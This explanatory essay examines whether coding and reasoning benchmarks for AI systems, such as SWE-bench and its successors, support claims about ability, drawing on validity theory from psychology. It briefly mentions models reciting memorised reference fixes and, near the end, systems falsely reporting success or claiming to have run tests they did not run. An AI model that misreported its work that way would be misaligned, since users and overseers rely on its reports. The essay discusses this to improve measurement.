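# The Validity of Benchmarks for AI Coding and Reasoning Assistants

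## How a coding or reasoning benchmark produces a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Coding benchmarks consist of programming tasks, such as fixing a bug in an existing program. Reasoning benchmarks consist of questions, mostly from mathematics and the sciences, that take several steps to answer. Both usually produce a single percentage. AI companies publish tables of these percentages when they release a new model, and readers take them as a measure of how good the model is. Whether readers are right to do so depends first on how the benchmark scores each attempt.

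### The parts of a benchmark

A coding task consists of a program's source code and an instruction, such as a description of a fault in the program. The AI system attempts the task in a test environment, usually a container, which is a disposable, sealed-off copy of an operating system with the right versions of all the software the program needs. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes the set-up CAIS used for one coding benchmark. It had 731 containers, one per task, each with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and a limit of 100 minutes per attempt. These settings affect the score, because a system that needs two hours to finish a task fails it.

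The model is a trained network that produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so other software, called the scaffold, does this for it. The scaffold passes the task to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or time runs out. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3% of the same set with another scaffold, CodeR.

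The gaps between scaffolds are smaller for newer models, but they can still change a ranking. In CAIS's runs, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, and 54.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Of two smaller versions of the model, "mini" led "nano" by 38.3% to 37.4% with Terminus-2, but "nano" led by 52.1% to 50.7% with Codex. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a company that tests models for prospective users, therefore reports coding scores for pairs of model and scaffold, such as 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

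The grader is whatever decides whether an answer passes. It may be a set of software tests, an answer key, a human reviewer or another model, and its verdict is usually a plain yes or no. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose answer the grader accepts. Models are random to a degree, though, and the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, build this into their definition of a score, which in simplified notation is

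$$y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j$$

where *M* is the number of tasks and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the system's attempt at task *j* passes. One run through the tasks gives an estimate of *y*, and repeated runs give a better one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each system tries every task five times and the score is the average over all attempts.

A benchmark percentage is incomplete without its rule for scoring repeated attempts. Some evaluators average the attempts, some count a task as solved if any attempt passes, and others require every attempt to pass. If a system solves a task half the time, averaging gives it a credit of 0.5. With five attempts, its chance of full credit is 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed.

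### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss open-source software. A user reports a fault there as an *issue*. A programmer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may merge. One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites.

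The issue is short. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django accepted usernames with a newline at the end, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Two validators, one for unaccented letters and one for letters of any alphabet, checked each name against the same pattern:

```
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

Here `^` marks the start of the name, the square brackets list the characters it may contain, the plus sign allows one or more of those characters, and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so "anna" followed by a newline passed the check. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, where `\Z` matches only at the very end.

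The programmer who took on the issue tried this, then put `^` back, because in this setting `^` and `\A` behave alike. The change that Django merged is the task's reference fix, the human-written solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints it, along with evidence that one model could recite it from memory. It alters one symbol in each validator:

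```
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A system attempting the task receives Grosse's text and Django's code from before the change. It does not receive the reference fix or the tests, although the public data file stores them in the same record as the text. SWE-bench's documentation labels the field containing the fix "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

In the two attempts that Johnson and Helm summarise, both systems found the right file and followed Grosse's suggestion to use `\A` and `\Z` in both validators. One system wrote two test scripts that failed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that checked only the pattern. It submitted its fix without running any of Django's own tests and left all three scripts behind. The other system confirmed the fault before submitting a fix and ran Django's 494 authentication tests, all of which passed.

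To grade the submitted change, the benchmark's software applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of tests that the system never saw. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, from a later Django release, shows how such tests work here. Each of the two username tests gives its validator a list of bad names, including "trailingnewline" followed by a newline, and passes only if the validator raises an error for every one. The test fails with the old pattern, which accepts that name, and passes with `\Z`. The same tests also include good names, such as "joe" and "jean-marc", so a change that rejected every username would fail.

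*Pass-to-pass* tests, or regression tests, pass on the old code and must still pass after the repair, to guard against repairs that break something else. The Django file has obvious candidates, such as a test that "godzilla" is too common to be a password. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The tests run the code and don't compare its text with the reference fix, so a fix that uses `\A` counts the same as one that uses `^`. A hasty repair and a thoroughly checked one also count the same if both work, each adding one task to the total.

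Jimenez and colleagues built many such tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped any task whose code failed to install or that had no fail-to-pass test. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task also has 51 tests that check existing behaviour. The average reference fix edits 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines, so the Django repair is small by comparison.

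### A question and an answer key

Most reasoning benchmarks need a simpler setup. The task is a question with a short, definite answer, and the grader compares the system's final answer with a key. For example, a question might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and the key would give 400. Only the final number counts, however much working the system shows. Because the same answer can take different forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, a program that recognises equivalent forms or a second model makes the comparison. The scaffold matters here too, because a system that can run code may simply count the numbers, which turns an arithmetic question into a very easy programming exercise.

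FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, is graded against an answer key. The key accepts one value, however the system reached it, whereas software tests can accept a program that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's top tier. For the models of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also cites HLE-Diamond, which mixes reasoning with knowledge, and CritPt v2, which covers physics.

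### From SWE-bench to the benchmarks of late 2026

The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its change from those, with little of what people now call a scaffold. By August 2024 the top score was 20%, and OpenAI suspected that some of the unsolved tasks were impossible. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each, and discarded every task in which any of them found a serious defect. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the tasks that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

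By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, and developers were moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of both benchmarks because of what audits found.

No single benchmark has replaced them. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models at the time of the study in October 2026. The reports include nine coding benchmarks in total, but only two appear in all three. SWE-bench Verified is not among the nine.

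| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Cited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Hand-written behaviour tests | All three models |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Automated tests | All three models |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Tests, other automatic checks and a model as judge | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | Automated checks | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SWE-Atlas, codebase questions | 124 | A model with a list of criteria | GPT-6 Astra |
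| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 in the original release | Tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865, including the public 731 | Tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | A browser agent that works through set procedures | Gemini 4 Argon |

Three of the nine benchmarks still carry the SWE-bench name. Others create their tasks differently. People wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch instead of adapting old pull requests, and project maintainers wrote the FrontierCode tasks. Several of the newer benchmarks also have few tasks, so each one has a larger effect on the score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a single task is worth 1.5 percentage points.

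### Four claims from one score

Imagine a system that scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. All that anyone has observed is that a grader accepted 400 answers. People use a figure like this to support four different claims:

1. The system solved these tasks.
2. It would solve similar tasks.
3. It has a general ability, such as skill at software engineering.
4. It is useful to the people who use it.

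Even the claim that a system "solved these tasks" is an inference. It assumes that the grader was right and that the system worked out the answers rather than finding them in the test environment. If 20 of the 400 accepted answers were wrong and 40 of the 100 rejected answers were right, the system solved 420 of the 500 tasks, and its score should have been 84% instead of 80%.

Generalizing from the score to similar tasks assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of them. If the builders had drawn the 500 tasks at random from a large pool, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, and the system would probably solve between 76.5% and 83.5% of the pool. But benchmark builders select tasks rather than sample them at random. SWE-bench includes roughly one in forty of the pull requests collected for it, all from popular Python projects and all with tests, so its scores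 can only be generalized to tasks like those. Generalizing also assumes that the model did not see the tasks in training, since a model that remembers an answer may not be able to solve a new problem.

Inferring a general ability from performance on these tasks requires assuming that the tasks cover the ability, or at least that a system good at them is good at the rest of it. Software engineers work out what a client needs, choose a design and review each other's code. The Django task requires none of this, because the issue text already gives the fault, its cause, its location in the code and a fix. Jimenez and colleagues nonetheless wrote that advances on SWE-bench are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous", which is a claim about both general ability and usefulness.

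Inferring from a score that a system is useful also assumes that the grader accepts what a user would accept, that the price and waiting time are tolerable, and that the successes help more than the failures hurt. A developer who receives all 500 answers does not know which 100 are bad and may have to check every one. A system can be useful without any general ability, though. One that could only repair Django would be a great help to Django's maintainers.

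Buyers, laboratories and forecasters use benchmark scores for different claims. Buyers want to know how useful a model is, so Artificial Analysis reports cost alongside score. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its general index at about 15% of the cost per task. Laboratories tend to make claims about general ability, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra as "state-of-the-art" in software engineering. Forecasters combine many benchmarks to track progress over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports such an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

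Safety teams use scores to judge whether a model is close to a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Buyers lose money when a score is too high, but for safety teams a score that is too low is often the more serious mistake, because they may approve a model that can do more than anyone thought. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to avoid such underestimates. It was using SWE-bench to track how far its models could act on their own, and had found that flawed tasks made them look less capable than they were.

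## Validity as support for a claim

The same score of 80% can be good evidence that a system repairs faults in Python programs but poor evidence that a hospital's software team would find it useful. Most specialists in testing therefore ask whether a score is valid for a particular claim, and would consider the question "is this benchmark valid?" incomplete. Their theory comes from psychology. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from test answers, and they call such an unobserved quality a construct. Skill at software engineering and the ability to reason are also constructs. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

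### Reliability, difficulty and realism

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. A benchmark that scored models by the number of comments in their code might give results within half a point of each other over five runs, but those results would not show whether the code works. A faulty grader can also be perfectly reliable if it rejects the same right answer every time. Low reliability still weakens a score as evidence. If each system's score varies between 50% and 70% from run to run, a 5-point gap after one run each is weak evidence that one system is better.

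A hard benchmark is valid only if its difficulty comes from the construct it is meant to measure. Part of the original SWE-bench's difficulty came from defective tasks.

Using tasks that resemble real work does not guarantee validity either. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, warned that "authentic" simulations of real tasks need particular care, because their rich context contains clues that may help people succeed for the wrong reasons. The Django task is a real repair to a real program, but its issue text contains the answer. Some tests are useful without resembling real work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but whose block test may predict something the employer does care about.

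### Two ways to fail

Messick names two threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A benchmark can have both problems. SWE-bench, for example, omits design and code review, so it underrepresents software engineering. Its scores also depend on the scaffold, which is irrelevant if the construct is the model's skill alone.

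Irrelevant influences can lower or raise a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that poor readers fail because of its wording. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI benchmarks. Some require a strict output format, and a model may fail on the format alone. Irrelevant easiness occurs when a pupil already knows the passage in a comprehension test. A model that can recite the reference fix for a Django bug from memory has the same advantage.

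People can disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Coding tasks with vague instructions raise the same problem. If the construct is writing code to a specification, having to guess what the user wanted contaminates the score. If the construct is software engineering, finding out what the user wanted is part of the job, and a benchmark with only precise instructions omits it.

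Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects what the test is meant to measure. They use correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that the other can account for. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant, so at most 84% is relevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to report a degree of validity in this way instead of declaring that a test "is valid".

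### Kinds of evidence

*Face validity*, as Berndt and colleagues define it for coding benchmarks, is whether a measure plausibly represents the construct. For example, repairing a fault in Django looks like programming in a way that counting a program's lines does not. Face validity is easy to assess but is weak evidence, because a task can look right and still have a broken grader.

*Content validity* is how well a test covers the tasks it is meant to represent. To establish it, Cronbach and Meehl recommend defining the universe of tasks that interests the tester and sampling from it systematically. A bank could list every job its programmers finished last year, sort the jobs by type and draw 200, with each type represented in proportion to its share of the list. The resulting benchmark would provide good evidence about that bank's work and much weaker evidence about programming in general.

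*Convergent* evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct. For example, two teams might independently build bug-fixing benchmarks that rank models in much the same order. If the orders differ, the result does not show whether the fault lies in one benchmark, the other or the idea of the construct, a point Cronbach and Meehl make about tests of people. *Discriminant* evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. If scores on the two bug-fixing benchmarks correlated as strongly with scores on a film-history quiz as with each other, both benchmarks might mostly reflect how much text a model had absorbed.

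*Predictive* evidence comes from comparing test scores with a criterion, an outcome outside the test. A researcher could record models' scores in March and count how many of their code changes maintainers merge between April and June. But the criterion may be no better than the test, because maintainers sometimes reject good changes they have no time to review. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust such a rating over the test. A test can even prove better than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, but they now trust a thermometer over touch.

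Evidence of validity can come from correlations, from experiments, and from studies of how people arrive at their answers, which Messick thought were possibly the most illuminating of all. Cronbach and Meehl explain that a higher test result after coaching counts in the test's favour if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and against it if only the result does. A similar experiment for coding would train a model on tasks like the benchmark's and check whether its work on unrelated projects also improves.

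### Three theories of validity

Psychologists agree on most of these methods but disagree about what the evidence has to establish. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases in which no criterion is good enough. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of lawlike relations that connect it with other constructs and, at some points, with observable things. A test measures the construct if its scores behave as the network predicts.

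They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. This is the pattern we would expect if the test measured anxiety rather than ambition.

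This method works only for people who accept the same network. If one researcher counts only open assault as aggression and another also counts repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggression and the first that it does not. Programmers similarly disagree about whether good code is code that works or code that a colleague can still understand in five years.

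Messick shifted attention from the construct to what people conclude and do based on a test. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) quotes Messick's 1989 definition of validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test, including unintended ones, as part of its validity.

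Kane turned this into a procedure. Testers had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kinds to collect, so they could choose whatever was easiest. Kane's remedy is to write out the *interpretive argument*, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision, and then to look for evidence where the chain is weakest. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) calls it the "interpretation/use argument". For a coding benchmark, the chain might run from accepted answers to solved tasks, then to similar tasks, general ability and usefulness. A buyer who suspects that the grader accepts code that no maintainer would merge should check that step first, because more studies of reliability would not resolve that doubt.

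*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offered a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlation is not enough on this account. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among primary-school children because both increase with age, but measuring children's feet is not a valid test of their reading.

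### Freiesleben's case for networks

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that claims about what language models can do need Cronbach and Meehl's account. The argument is that people who hear that someone reasons well expect that person to cope with mathematical problems and complicated legal cases, and probably to have a good memory, and that they carry these expectations over to a model. Anyone who uses a benchmark to say that a model can "reason" should therefore be able to state what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities.

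Freiesleben then rejects the causal definition as too demanding, because it requires that an attribute inside the model produce the scores. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing as convincing for reasoning. Defining reasoning as a pattern of behaviour would not save the causal account, because success on one kind of problem does not cause success on another. Only correlations would remain, and a network already describes those. Freiesleben also finds it too restrictive to defend the account by refusing to attribute capabilities to models at all, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

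Messick and Kane's approach doesn't require a hidden attribute, but Freiesleben thinks it does little to clarify what the construct is. He notes that even Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. The remaining option is the network approach, which defines "reasoning" by its relations to other abilities and assumes nothing about the model's internals. Networks may also suit models better than people, because running another benchmark on the same model is easy, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

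Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities. It treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. Researchers would validate a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a weighted average. They would then check, across many models, that the average correlates with working memory and does not correlate with emotional intelligence. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, something would be wrong with either the benchmarks or the theory. Researchers could not tell which from the data alone, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

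Freiesleben shows that causal validity is hard to establish for models, but a defender of the causal account can reasonably answer that this is no reason to stop wanting it. Borsboom and colleagues define what validity is, which is a separate matter from how to find out whether a test has it. Freiesleben quotes their warning that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Many different qualities could fit the same place in a loose network, especially if newer models improve at almost everything at once. Freiesleben correctly replies that real causes would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary, but that does not make it sufficient. Researchers can also gather causal evidence without a full map of a model's interior, by retraining the model to change one skill and checking whether the score changes accordingly.

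The best reply from Messick and Kane's side is that many claims need no theory of capability. A company that wants to know whether a system can repair its code can sample faults from that code and have its engineers judge the repairs. It does not matter to the company whether this counts as reasoning. Freiesleben is concerned with complex constructs, and accepts that the inferential tradition has more to offer on the legal and ethical implications of scores, and that a network for models may turn out to differ from the human one. Freiesleben's argument is strongest for words such as "reasoning", which people first learned to use about each other. Benchmark builders who use these words should give their readers a network, but a model that fits the network may still lack the ability.

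### A ranking by training compute

An imaginary benchmark shows how the theories differ. It has no tasks and ranks models by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train each one. Suppose that across 40 current models, training compute correlates 0.9 with quality, meaning the share of a model's code changes that careful maintainers judge fit to merge. That would be a high correlation for a benchmark. Would the ranking then measure quality?

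Under the causal definition, a score based on compute does not measure a model's quality. Compute contributes to quality, but quality does not affect compute, because the developer used the compute before anyone knew how good the model would be. If the developer doubles the compute by adding scrambled text to the training data, the score rises without any improvement in quality. If the developer then corrects a recurring fault in the model with a little extra training, its quality improves but the score barely changes.

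The network account leads to the same conclusion only if the network is detailed enough. If its only law is that quality increases with compute, the ranking counts as valid. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar danger in intelligence tests. Test builders choose questions that older children answer better, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school pupils would be suspect, because some eight-year-olds should do better than some ten-year-olds. Any serious theory of programming skill predicts that models with equal compute will differ in quality, but the ranking gives them equal scores.

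For Messick and Kane, validity depends on how the ranking is used. A buyer choosing between two typical models, with no other information about them, could defend relying on it. Investors could not defend rewarding developers for their place in it, because that would give developers a reason to waste compute.

The ranking, then, predicts quality without measuring it, and the prediction holds only while developers go on training models in the usual way. A real coding benchmark can have the same fault in a less obvious form, because its scores and the models' quality may both rise with compute. One check is the partial correlation, the correlation between score *s* and quality *q* that remains after allowing for compute *c*. If the relations are roughly straight lines, it is

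$$r_{sq\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sq}-r_{sc}\,r_{qc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{qc}^2)}}$$

Suppose that a benchmark's scores correlate 0.80 with model quality, and that scores and quality each correlate 0.90 with compute. The partial correlation between score and quality, controlling for compute, is (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. Among models with equal compute, the benchmark doesn't help identify the better one. Compute also predicts quality better than the benchmark does, so a buyer would do better to compare models by compute and ignore the benchmark.

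### When a score is meaningless

Critics who call a score "meaningless" may mean anything from "a little too high" to "no evidence at all", and none of these theories gives the word an exact sense. The working definition proposed here is that a score is meaningless for a claim when it is as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. For a score *S* and a claim *C*, this means that

$$\frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)} = 1$$

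The fraction is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the claim after seeing the score equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Say a company has tried 50 coding systems. Its maintainers merged more than half of the changes from 20 of them, the "good" systems, and half or fewer from the other 30. It is now considering a new system, and on this record it puts the chance that the system is good at 40%. Then it learns that the system scored above 80% on a benchmark. How much this matters depends on how the earlier systems did on the same benchmark:

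| Benchmark | Good systems above 80% | Other systems above 80% | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the new system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 9 of 30 | 3 | 67% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 27 of 30 | 1 | 40% |

On benchmark B, 90% of the good systems scored above 80%, and so did 90% of the others. A salesperson could truthfully cite the first figure, but a score above 80% doesn't help the company judge whether a system is good.

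A score can be informative in this sense without measuring anything. High compute is much more likely for a good model than for a bad one, so a ranking by compute is some evidence of quality, even though it fails the causal definition. A likelihood ratio below 1 is also informative because it counts against the claim.

A *biased* score is wrong in a consistent direction. If a grader rejects one in ten of every system's correct answers and makes no other mistakes, a system that solves 80% of the tasks scores 72%. The claim that it solved only 72% is false, but a reader who knows about the bias can correct the score, and the ranking of the systems doesn't change.

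A *noisy* score varies by chance. Noise pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1, but more measurement can make up for it. If three results each have a ratio of 1.5 and their errors are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Meaningless results each have a ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is 1 however many there are.

A score can also be informative only for a weaker claim. Suppose that all 50 of the company's systems can repair a simple, clearly described fault. The company also has records of 50 older systems that cannot, and none of these is good. Only 5 of the older systems scored above 80% on benchmark B. For the claim that a system can repair simple faults, the ratio is 45/50 divided by 5/50, or 9, so a score above 80% is strong evidence. Across all 100 systems, such a score is also some evidence that a system is good, with a ratio of 18/20 divided by 32/80, or 2.25,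 because a system that scores this high is unlikely to be one of the older ones. Once the company knows that a system can repair simple faults, the ratio for being good drops back to 1. If every system on its shortlist can repair such faults, benchmark B does not help the company choose between them.

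## What the benchmarks say they measure and what they leave out

Nobody can tell whether a benchmark covers an ability until someone has defined that ability. But when Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, more than a fifth did not define what the benchmark was measuring.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit, such as those about speed or energy use, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these by hand and kept 445. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about how the benchmark's builders defined the ability they were testing, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

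Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% gave any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty, so readers of the other 84% could not tell whether a small lead was real or due to chance. Many builders also used convenience samples, meaning tasks chosen because they were easy to get. According to the review's results, 12.3% relied on them entirely and another 27.0% in part, although a later passage gives 27.0% as the total.

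Benchmarks built from convenience samples, such as existing exams, can leave out part of an ability without anyone noticing. AIME, an American mathematics exam for school pupils, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore provides little evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert assessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also provides little evidence about coding, because only 5.7% of the papers were about generating code and the sample excludes benchmarks that companies announce in blog posts, as several leading ones now are.

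### Nine coding benchmarks and their constructs

Berndt and colleagues tried to identify the constructs that the nine coding benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were meant to measure. One researcher, with help from a language model, read the publication that introduced each benchmark and noted any construct it stated. They excluded FrontierSWE because its blog post contained too little information. Of the other eight publications, only those for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated a construct, and both named software engineering capability. The researcher had to infer the constructs for the remaining six benchmarks from their tasks.

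Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) write that they designed SWE-Bench Pro, one of the six, to capture "realistic, complex, enterprise-level problems", which describes the tasks but not the ability they test. Berndt and colleagues inferred that this ability is "software development capability", and noted that the benchmark covers a small part of it: changing a codebase to match a written description, with automated tests checking the result.

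Two out of eight is a strict count, and a more lenient reader would also count FrontierCode, making three. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) states that the benchmark measures "mergeability", whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, and divides this into six parts, from correct behaviour to readability. Berndt and colleagues still list the benchmark's construct as inferred.

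Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate. The exception is Vibe Code Bench. In that benchmark, a system builds a whole web application from a written description, and a browser agent tries to use it. Each procedure the agent follows passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The application's score is the share of procedures that pass, so a half-working application earns some credit. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also report scores from a model that judges the work against a list of criteria.

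A pass rate also does not show which tasks a system failed. Readers can break it down only if the builders label the tasks. Of the seven benchmarks with public data, four label every task with its programming language and two label every task with its difficulty.

Berndt and colleagues caution that they identified possible threats to validity "without establishing that any benchmark is invalid". They did not check how the benchmarks' builders had validated them, and a good test can be poorly described. If a description doesn't say what construct a benchmark is meant to measure, readers can't judge its coverage. Showing that the coverage is bad requires finding systems that score well on the benchmark but do badly at what it omits.

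*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) compares MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores on SWE-bench differ by only 2.8 points. When the models had to build whole applications, the gap was 42.7 points. Anyone who treated SWE-bench scores as a measure of programming ability would have expected the two to perform about equally. Part of the difference between the gaps may come from difficulty, because an easier benchmark leaves strong models less room to pull ahead.

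### What users may mean by quality

People who use a coding assistant want more from it than code that passes tests. The table lists seven things they may mean by quality and how the nine benchmarks treat each one.

| Quality | Treatment in the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct work | All nine score it |
| Maintainable code | FrontierCode scores it, as does SWE-Atlas in its refactoring tasks |
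| Following instructions | Mostly indirect, through tests of the requested behaviour; FrontierCode also checks project rules and unnecessary changes |
| Asking when a request is unclear | No score |
| Low cost | Outside the score, though some leaderboards list it |
| Speed | A time limit at most, though some leaderboards list the time taken |
| Honest reporting of failure | No general score; SWE-Atlas checks one kind of report in its test-writing tasks |

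Maintainability is the best-documented omission. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which a system reorganizes code without changing what the program does. To pass, the system must break nothing and meet mandatory criteria such as removing duplicated code. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. The models met those criteria roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often, because they tended to leave the reorganization unfinished.

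The only part of SWE-Atlas that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra cites is the codebase questions, which a system answers with an explanation instead of new code. FrontierCode is therefore the only benchmark in the three reports that scores maintainability, and the report on Gemini 4 Argon does not include it.

Scoring maintainability again raises the question of what counts as irrelevant. In one FrontierCode task, a system must send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the code and fixed it later.

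No benchmark in the group gives credit for asking the user a good question. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* points out that benchmark builders often remove ambiguous tasks. This also removes the occasions for asking. FrontierCode's instructions are short, and the system has to infer what the maintainer wants. SWE-Atlas includes some deliberately vague requests but allows only one message from the user. A system that stopped to ask would have nothing to submit, so the scores reward guessing. A user who tells an assistant to delete "old accounts" might much prefer that it ask how old rather than guess.

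Pass rates also don't measure what a system tells the user about its work. A system that reports it could not repair a fault gets the same zero as one that falsely reports success, although the false report is far more dangerous to a user who relies on it. SWE-Atlas's test-writing tasks come closest to checking honesty. The system must list every test it added, and a model checks the list against the code. This catches a false list of tests but not, for example, a false claim to have run them.

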